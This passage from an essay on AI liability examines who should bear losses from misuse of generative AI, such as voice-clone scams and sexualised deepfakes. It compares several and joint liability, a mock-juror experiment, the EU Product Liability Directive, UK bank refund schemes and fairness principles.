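Suppose the deployer faces ten such losses a year, worth $1 million in total. A check costing $300,000 would prevent half of them, and a court would regard installing it as due care. Without the check, the deployer expects to pay $200,000 under several liability, so it would rather pay damages than install the check. Under joint and several liability it expects to pay $900,000, so it installs the check. It then owes nothing for the remaining losses, because joint and several liability applies only to parties at fault.

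The stronger incentive also makes a court's mistakes more expensive. As in the voice-clone example, a company facing the whole loss will comply with a court's standard even when compliance costs more than the fraud it prevents.

Neither rule influences a user with no money. A user who can pay faces the same $70,000 under either rule if contribution works. A victim bears $10,000 for her own fault under both rules. Several liability also leaves her with the absent user's share, which gives her more reason to be careful. Contributory negligence gives her the most reason, but it gives a company little reason to take care if the company expects juries to find some fault in nearly every victim.

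Several liability works especially badly when the user is a deliberate fraudster, because a careless deployer pays less the worse the absent user behaved. A jury would probably assign the fraudster nearly all the fault. If it assigned him 95% and the deployer 5%, the victim would collect $5,000, even though the deployer could have prevented the fraud just as easily as before.

The main objection to joint and several liability is that a party with a tiny share of the fault can owe an enormous amount. In another example from Nguyen and colleagues, a rich defendant with 1% of the fault may have to pay $99,000 because the main wrongdoer has little money. Juries can't measure fault that precisely, so a guess that a defendant's share is 1% rather than zero could decide who bears almost the entire loss.

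### How mock jurors divide fault

This objection is stronger if jurors would blame a rich company a little just to make it pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people do this by asking 199 Americans recruited online to each judge two of four imaginary cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data, each with a $100,000 loss.

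In the kidnapping case, a fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings on a forum. An anonymous scammer uses one to rob her husband. The couple sue the fan and the AI company, but not the scammer, whom the police never found. There is no evidence that the scammer used the recording made with the company's tool.

In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, so they divided it again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

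Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) put some blame on the AI system in at least one case. The AI received some blame in about 16% of verdicts on the fake kidnapping and 40% of those on the leaked manuscript, where it had memorised the text and repeated it to strangers.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked at where this blame went once the AI was no longer an option. In 71 of 97 verdicts (73%), some of it moved to the victim, the user or both. But this count includes jurors who simply scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for such scaling, blame shifted towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors favour the company. Even that figure may include jurors who would have changed their minds anyway, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still available.

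Three participants each first assigned 10% of the fault in the manuscript case to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows their second answers and what the victim would recover if the user had no money.

| How the AI's 15% moved | Victim / deployer / user | Several liability | Joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the deployer | 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
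| In proportion | 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| More to the victim and user | 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim when blame moves to a penniless user, but not when it moves to her.

Learning about the legal thresholds rarely changed a verdict. Among participants who learned about a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that didn't. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. When the rules were pooled, the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6. Participants whose verdicts crossed a threshold tended to give new reasons about the facts and never mentioned the money. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would have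 to pay everyone's share, after assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe.

The test of ordinary joint and several liability is the most relevant. In that group, 58 of 68 verdicts had put no fault on the deployer, so participants could have invented some, but only two did. However, nobody told them that the user couldn't pay. Judges usually keep this from real juries too, but a juror in a fraud case can easily guess that an anonymous scammer will never pay.

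Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause harm that can't be divided. They point out that Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some pollution cases. Nguyen and colleagues accept that small companies would face larger bills in return for better safeguards.

The experiment gives only modest support to the proposal. Participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and argue with one another. The experiment and the proposal also cover only unintentional wrongs. The proposal would therefore not apply to a deployer whose carelessness helped a deliberate fraudster, though in such cases the victim is most likely to need someone other than the fraudster to pay.

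### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

European law is about to adopt joint and several liability for software companies. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems that run in the cloud (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). A company is liable without proof of carelessness if its product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the defect caused the damage.

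Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Article 13 matters more for misuse because it prevents a company from paying less on the ground that a third party also caused the damage. The preamble's example is someone who exploits a security flaw. A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault. If the Directive covered the $100,000 loss and the deployer's product were defective, the victim could therefore recover $90,000, as under joint and several liability.

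Much of the harm from misuse is of a kind that the Directive doesn't cover, however.

| Harm | Covered if a defect caused it? |
|---|---|
| Money sent to a fake kidnapper | No |
| Medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Loss of privacy from a sexual deepfake | No |
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Destruction of family photographs by malware | Yes |
| Destruction of data used for work | No |

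Deborah Del Mastro couldn't have recovered her family's $5,400 under these rules, because the loss was purely financial. If the call had left her with a recognised psychological injury, she could have claimed for treatment and lost income, but she would still have had to identify the tool. Victims keep any rights they have under other laws, such as those on data protection.

A victim must also show that the product was defective, and it is unclear whether a missing safeguard against crime would count as a defect. The preamble extends foreseeable use to some misuse, but its examples are inattentive machine operators and children, and elsewhere it limits foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A fraud victim could reasonably argue that an easily jailbroken model resembles software with a security flaw, but courts haven't tested that argument.

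Victims do get help with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The company can try to rebut that presumption. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If courts treat the EU's ban on nudification apps as such a rule, it might help a victim with a psychological injury.

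The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects. A volunteer who publishes a voice model is therefore probably exempt, while a business that sells a service based on it is not. A large company that gives away a model to promote its paid services is a harder case, because supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity.

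The EU also considered an AI Liability Directive but dropped the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

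### Indemnity contracts and Colorado's rule

Developers and deployers can also divide losses by contract. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover what the other has to pay. Nguyen and colleagues leave the split between developer and deployer to such contracts, since both are usually businesses that can negotiate.

Letting a developer and a deployer divide a loss by agreement is reasonable when they can judge each other's precautions. Suppose the developer could spend $1 million on a safeguard that prevents $3 million in damages, but the deployer has agreed to cover them all. The developer saves nothing by adding the safeguard. The deployer would pay for the safeguard, but only if it could tell whether it worked, which deployers often can't.

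The Directive lets a company that has compensated an injured person seek recovery from others that are liable, but no contract can limit what the company owes that person. When a manufacturer uses a small firm's software as a component, the manufacturer can agree not to seek the cost of a defect from that firm. This protects small developers, and victims are still compensated provided the manufacturer is solvent.

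The ban on limiting liability applies only to the kinds of damage the Directive covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

Colorado has gone further in restricting indemnities, but only for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to important decisions, such as those about employment or education, that automated systems materially influence. In a discrimination lawsuit over such a decision, the court must assign developers and deployers their shares of the fault. The act creates no new joint and several liability. It generally voids clauses that make one company cover another's liability for its own discriminatory acts,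 though companies can still buy insurance.

The act would be a poor model for rules on misuse. It makes a developer liable only when the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for. No voice-cloning company markets its product for fake kidnappings, so a similar rule for fraud would protect almost every developer from liability, even careless ones.

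### How payment firms share scam losses

Banks and other payment firms already share losses from deliberate fraud. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund, which is capped at £85,000 per claim. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a customer who didn't take enough care. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) lists what customers must do, including heeding warnings and reporting scams promptly.

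Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied to certain phishing losses since December 2024, but it doesn't cover payments the customer authorised. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, a 2025 law, can extend to digital platforms, which must take reasonable steps to prevent and disrupt scams once the government designates their sector.

| Scheme | Who pays | When the customer bears the loss |
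|---|---|---|
| UK | Sending and receiving firms, half each | The customer was careless, or the payment was outside the scheme |
| Singapore | The bank if it missed a listed duty; otherwise the phone company if it missed one | Both met their duties |
| Australia | Companies that broke their duties | No company did |

The UK scheme refunds victims most reliably, but its equal split weakens incentives, as in the voice-clone example. Even so, receiving firms now pay half of each refund, far more than most paid before. In Singapore, a bank that misses a duty bears the whole loss, as it would under negligence. The phone company has a weaker incentive because it pays nothing when the bank is also at fault.

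Frontier Economics found that the value of scams over the UK's main instant payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, between 2023 and the scheme's first year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%, including losses from scams outside the scheme. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on fraud prevention, claims and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

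These figures come from a before-and-after comparison, because the scheme covered every firm at once. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the scheme worked. But firms with unusually high fraud in one year might well have improved anyway. Interviews provide additional evidence, since many firms said the refund rules had led them to strengthen their controls.

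Banks' own figures seem to show the opposite. Seers reported for Reuters in June that losses to authorised push payment fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. The banks' trade association, UK Finance, which produced those figures, counts scams when banks close the claims, whereas Frontier Economics counts them when they happen. Investment scams can take a long time to discover, so many of the investment scam claims that banks closed in 2025 were probably for scams that began before the scheme. UK Finance replies that transaction dates alone give an incomplete picture, and that refunds aren't stopping fraud.

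Some fraud may also have moved to payments the scheme doesn't cover. The consumer group Which? notes sharp increases in scams involving two such types, international transfers and transfers within the same bank, though this doesn't prove that fraud moved there. The scheme wouldn't have covered Del Mastro's payments at Walmart and Walgreens either.

Customers who expect refunds may become careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the scheme, sees no indication that people have become significantly less cautious. It reports that firms refunded 88% of eligible losses in the first 18 months and rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. The low rejection rate is weak evidence of continued caution, because it also depends on how strictly firms judge their customers. Frontier Economics separately found no evidence that changes in customers'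 behaviour had affected fraud, but only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. The rest couldn't have become careless because of it, so any effect could grow as awareness spreads.

### Adding AI companies

UK Finance wants other industries to share responsibility. Its June press release, reprinted as Verafin's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026), says that 66% of authorised push payment cases start online and 17% through telecommunications networks. Banks would gain from sharing the losses, but the figures suggest that banks see most scams late. The figures make a stronger case for including social networks and phone companies than AI companies, because they don't show how many scammers used AI.

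Splitting each refund three ways would be the simplest way to add an AI company, but it would further weaken the banks' incentives. A control that costs a bank 40p for every £1 of fraud it prevents is worthwhile if the bank pays half of each refund, but not if it pays a third. The AI company would also need to know which scams to pay for. A transfer record identifies both banks, but a cloned voice on the telephone rarely identifies the tool that made it.

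A better approach would be for banks to refund the victim first and then claim contribution from any AI company that had failed in a specific duty, such as checking consent before cloning a voice. Suppose two banks each pay £2,500 towards a £5,000 refund, and a court finds the AI company 40% responsible for the loss because it didn't check consent. The banks would recover £2,000 from the company. The victim wouldn't have to wait for the dispute to end, and an AI company that had run the check would owe nothing.

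Banks are also better placed than victims to identify the tool. They see thousands of cases, so they could pool recordings and test them for the hidden watermarks that some companies put in synthetic speech. They could also cover many scams in one lawsuit.

A duty to cooperate would also help here. A voice-cloning company could search its logs for a recording that a bank had traced to a fraud, although keeping those logs would reduce its customers' privacy. If the scammer had used an open-weight model on his own computer, the banks would usually pay the whole refund. That would still give them a reason to improve their checks on suspicious transfers.

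## Which division is fair

In the first example of a voice-cloning service, a negligence rule left 40 families with losses of $5,000 each, while strict liability spread the same harm over 100,000 subscribers at $2 each. Apart from legal costs, the two results are equally efficient. People who find one of them unfair usually rely on one of five principles, which often conflict.

### Five principles

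Corrective justice, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, holds that someone who wrongfully causes a loss owes it to the victim to repair it, whether or not paying would deter anyone. On this view, a company that took due care did no wrong and owes nothing, so the victim bears any loss the misuser doesn't pay for.

The benefit principle holds that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the resulting harm. A Minnesota court came close to applying it in a 1910 case that Fletcher (1972) discusses in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*. A captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage. Staying was reasonable, but the court still made the shipping company pay because it had in effect used the dock owner's property to protect its own. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, a LessWrong forum post, makes the related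 argument that sellers of products with a high potential for misuse should know their customers and insure everyone else against harm those customers can't pay for.

Fletcher's own principle is reciprocity, which gives victims a right to compensation when they suffer from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks they impose on the defendant. Two pilots flying near each other impose the same risk on each other, so neither owes compensation for a collision unless one was careless. But a pilot who crashes into a house owes the homeowner compensation, because the homeowner posed no comparable risk to the pilot. Fletcher bases this principle on an equal right to security, so the usefulness of flying is irrelevant. He contrasts it with a "paradigm of reasonableness", which resembles the Hand formula and leaves victims to bear their own losses when the risk does more good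 than harm.

Fletcher also separates the victim's right to compensation from whether the defendant should be the one to pay it. A defendant has an excuse if he acted under compulsion or couldn't have known about the risk. In one case, the court excused a cab driver who endangered pedestrians by jumping from his moving cab to escape a gunman.

A fourth principle is that burdens should depend on ability to pay. But *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* quotes a federal appeals court's statement that ability to pay "is not alone sufficient to justify legal responsibility".

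Finally, nobody should have to give up ordinary freedoms to avoid someone else's crime. Fletcher's theory supports this, because under it, victims lose their claim only if they impose an excessive risk on the defendant, and a woman who posts a holiday photograph doesn't endanger anyone.

### Three cases

In the first of three hypothetical cases, a stranger uses a hosted image editor to make sexualised pictures from a woman's holiday photographs, as many people did with Grok. In the second, a caller uses a cloned voice to persuade an elderly man to send $5,000 to rescue his grandson. In the third, a volunteer publishes an open-weight voice model to help people who have lost their speech, and a fraudster uses it. The police can't find the person who misused the tool in any of these cases, so the table shows who else should pay.

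| Principle | Sexualised images | Cloned voice | Volunteer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective justice | The company, if careless | The company, if careless | The volunteer, if careless |
| Benefit | The company | The company | Any company that earns money from the model |
| Reciprocity | The company | The company | The volunteer, unless he has an excuse |
| Ability to pay | The company | The company or a bank | Taxpayers |
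| Ordinary freedom | Not the woman | Not the man, unless a small precaution was enough | No clear answer |

The principles mostly agree about the sexualised images. They differ only when the company was careful, in which case it would owe the woman nothing under corrective justice but would owe her compensation under reciprocity. Reciprocity gives that result only if the company, and not just its user, is treated as the source of the risk. Fletcher discusses an English case in which contractors carelessly built a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay, although he wasn't responsible for the contractors' carelessness. But the contractors were working for him, whereas a fraudster isn't working for an AI company. Trout notes that earlier research nonetheless used Fletcher's principle to recommend strict liability for AI.

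The principles lead to different conclusions about the man's own conduct in the voice-clone case. A contributory-negligence defence might leave him with nothing because he didn't call his grandson back. Under reciprocity, he would receive compensation, since believing a phone call puts nobody else at risk. Slavny (2024) rejects reciprocity in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, arguing that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. Avoidability seems relevant when the precaution takes a minute, but calling back is much harder for someone who thinks he can hear his grandson crying. He deserves at least as much sympathy as the cab driver.

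The volunteer is the hardest case. He exposes millions of people to a risk that they don't impose on him, so reciprocity counts against him. But he earns nothing, and most of the benefit goes to others, which counts in his favour on Slavny's view. He can't easily plead ignorance, because fraud is an obvious use of a voice model. If he did have an excuse, the victim would still have a right to compensation, and Fletcher suggests that such victims might have priority in a social insurance scheme. That seems better than bankrupting the volunteer or telling the victim she has no claim.

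The volunteer could also argue that publishing software is an ordinary freedom, which he shouldn't lose because of criminals. His claim is weaker than the woman's because her photographs expose only her to misuse, while his model exposes strangers.

### When the cheapest precaution is to withdraw

Suppose each woman on a local council has a 5% chance per year that someone will make sexualised images of her with a tool that is already on thousands of computers. If the images do $10,000 of harm, her expected loss is $500. She could reduce it to $100 by removing her photographs and avoiding cameras, which would cost her $200. The only alternative is a scanning system that costs $600 per woman, which is more than the harm it could prevent.

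The women are therefore the least-cost avoiders. If they all withdraw, the total cost is $300,000, compared with $500,000 if none do. A court that cared only about efficiency would call it careless to stay visible and would deny compensation to any woman who did.

This result conflicts with corrective justice, reciprocity and the benefit principle, because the women have done nothing wrong, endangered nobody and gained nothing from the tool. If they could count on full compensation, they would have no financial reason to withdraw, and the total cost would be $200,000 higher. Spending that much so that they can appear in public like anyone else seems worthwhile.

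An economist could reply that the $200 leaves out what other people lose when councillors withdraw from public view or women decide not to stand for election. If that loss exceeds $200 per councillor, withdrawal is inefficient as well as unfair. The loss may well be that large for councillors, but this argument gives little protection to a private person whose photographs few strangers would miss. Anyone who thinks she has the same right to post them has to accept that the fair rule sometimes costs more than the efficient one.

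The freedom principle doesn't determine who should pay instead. When the misuser can't be found and the tool can't be recalled, the realistic choices are taxpayers and a compensation fund.

### Who pays in the end

A company that pays damages usually passes on some of the cost. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) point out in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* that when corporations pay more for injuries to third parties, this affects prices and wages. If liability adds a small cost *t* per customer in a competitive market, the price rises by about

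*tS*/(*S* + *D*)

where *S* and *D* are the percentages by which supply and demand change when the price changes by 1%. If *t* is $2, *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, customers pay $1.50 more, and the company's owners, staff and suppliers bear the other 50 cents. Customers who can easily leave bear less. An audiobook narrator who depends on her cloned voice for work would bear more than someone who uses the service for birthday jokes.

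Making subscribers pay fits the benefit principle fairly well, since they benefit from the product that creates the risk. They would still pay for crimes they had no part in, and a flat charge takes a larger share of a student's income than of a banker's. But $2 is a small burden for either, while a $5,000 loss would take a quarter of an uninsured pensioner's $20,000 savings. Trout cites a similar argument by Vladeck, that developers or manufacturers should be liable partly because they can better absorb or spread costs.

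Lawful users lose out when the company refuses their requests, and the price doesn't reflect that loss. A security researcher whose work looks suspicious may lose access to a tool she needs, and unlike a fraud victim, she will rarely have a claim against anyone. Like the councillors, she is giving up an ordinary freedom to prevent someone else's crime, so the principle that protects their photographs is also an argument against overly broad refusals.

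Small developers may leave the market. Trout accepts that liability would create barriers to entry but cites research suggesting that the industry will produce monopolies anyway. Monopolies are more plausible for the most advanced models than for voice cloning, where Consumer Reports alone examined six companies. Suppose a required safeguard costs a large company 20 cents per user and drives out its smaller rivals. If the company can then raise its price by $1 per user, it gains 80 cents per user from a rule meant to make it pay for preventing misuse.

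There is little direct evidence on who would gain or lose from AI liability. Medical devices may be the best comparison. Spier and Van Loo quote Galasso and Luo's finding that, on average, high liability creates more demand for new devices than it suppresses, because people adopt them to protect themselves from lawsuits. If AI is similar, companies that sell consent checks and fraud detectors could gain. In the UK's refund scheme for bank transfers, fraud victims gained directly, and banks' customers and shareholders probably shared the extra costs.

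### Whom the public expects to pay

In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in legal damages across 37 scenarios. Participants held both responsible but expected developers to pay more. The amounts varied widely between scenarios, depending partly on how morally wrong the event seemed and whether it had victims. *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), a handbook chapter, also reports that people expect developers to bear the largest share in most cases. It seems to draw on the same research, so it adds little independent support.

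In one experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 81 people read about a user who told an AI to hack bank accounts. The developer had discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants blamed the user more than the developer, but they rated the two about equally as causes of the harm and thought the developer was better able to foresee it. Because they rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, their answers don't show how they would divide the cost. The developer had also been reckless, so the experiment can't show what people would demand of a careful one.

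People answer differently when the question is about prevention. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans, many of whom wanted users and the public, as well as government and industry, to help address the risks. It also cites a survey by David and colleagues in which people generally gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility than corporations.

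Some of these intuitions are hard to defend. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments with 2,668 people about cars that injured a pedestrian. Participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, although none of them controlled the car. This was because they expected people who use driverless cars to foresee the consequences. By the same logic, people might blame a woman for posting photographs because she knows what image editors can do.

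Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors sometimes shift blame from an AI system to the victim. They also cite research by Hans, which found no support for the simple theory that jurors make corporations pay because corporations are rich. Hans's jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, but they were also more suspicious of injured people.

Public opinion deserves some weight because juries apply it, and because a rule that most people think is unfair may not last. But public opinion is a better guide to who is to blame than to who should ultimately pay. Someone who wants the developer to pay may be imagining rich shareholders, and might change their mind after learning that subscribers would bear most of the cost.

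### Leaving distribution to taxes

Kaplow and Shavell argue that legal rules should be efficient and that governments should use taxes and benefits to redistribute income. If high earners pay a 30% income tax and an inefficient legal rule transfers another 1% of their income to the poor, they keep 69 cents of each additional dollar they earn. With an efficient rule and a 31% tax, they would still keep 69 cents and have the same reason to work, and the poor would receive the same amount. The government could then make everyone better off with the resources that the inefficient rule had wasted.

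In one example, incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and accidents cost each person $1,000 under an efficient rule. A redistributive rule lowers the cost to $500 for the poorest and raises it to $2,000 for the richest, which brings the average to $1,250. If the government restores the efficient rule and adjusts taxes to leave everyone as well off as under the redistributive rule, it collects an extra $250 per person on average.

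There is a strong argument against making AI companies pay more simply because they are rich. If rich companies owed double damages, they would have an incentive to refuse too many requests, and poor subscribers would share the cost.

The main reply is that the government may never make the transfer. Fennell and McAdams, in *The Distributive Deficit in Law and Economics*, dispute the assumption that Congress will use taxes to offset any change in distribution that legal rules cause. They argue that redistribution through legal rules may increase welfare if it faces fewer political obstacles than redistribution through taxes. Liscow, in *Democratic Law and Economics*, suggests that taxes face one such obstacle because people think they should reflect what taxpayers deserve and keep separate "mental policy accounts" for different policies. Voters who want an AI company to compensate a poor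 fraud victim may therefore oppose giving her the same money through the tax system.

Efficiency can also favour the rich because it measures benefits by willingness to pay, as Liscow argues in *Is Efficiency Biased?*. Suppose a bank can spend $50,000 to protect either one rich customer from a $100,000 fraud or 20 poorer customers from losing $2,000 each. Only the first option passes a cost-benefit test, though the 20 poorer customers may suffer more. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* replies that it makes little sense to call a policy biased if the rich pay for what they receive. That answers the objection if the bank charges the rich customer for her own protection, but not if all 21 customers share the bill.

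Weisbach (2024) defends the tax system on different grounds. Legal rules often redistribute in opposite directions, so their effects on distribution partly cancel out while their efficiency costs add up. If one rule moves $10 million to the poor and another moves $9 million back, and each wastes $2 million, the poor gain $1 million at a cost of $4 million. This seems a good reason for courts not to try to correct the general distribution of income, even if legislators do too little.

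But most of the fairness principles aren't about income. Kaplow and Shavell themselves say they are discussing the overall distribution of income or wealth, "not entitlement to payment based on desert". If a stranger turns a woman's photographs into sexual images, he owes her compensation even if she is richer than he is. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Liscow also argues that legal rules can sometimes identify who should receive help better than an income tax can. A tax based only on income would treat a pensioner who lost $5,000 to a voice-cloning scam the same as a neighbour with the same pension who lost nothing.

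The tax argument is also weaker when the fairer rule is nearly as efficient as the alternative. In the first voice-cloning example, strict liability adds only the cost of handling the 40 families' claims, which at $2,000 each is at most 80 cents per subscriber.
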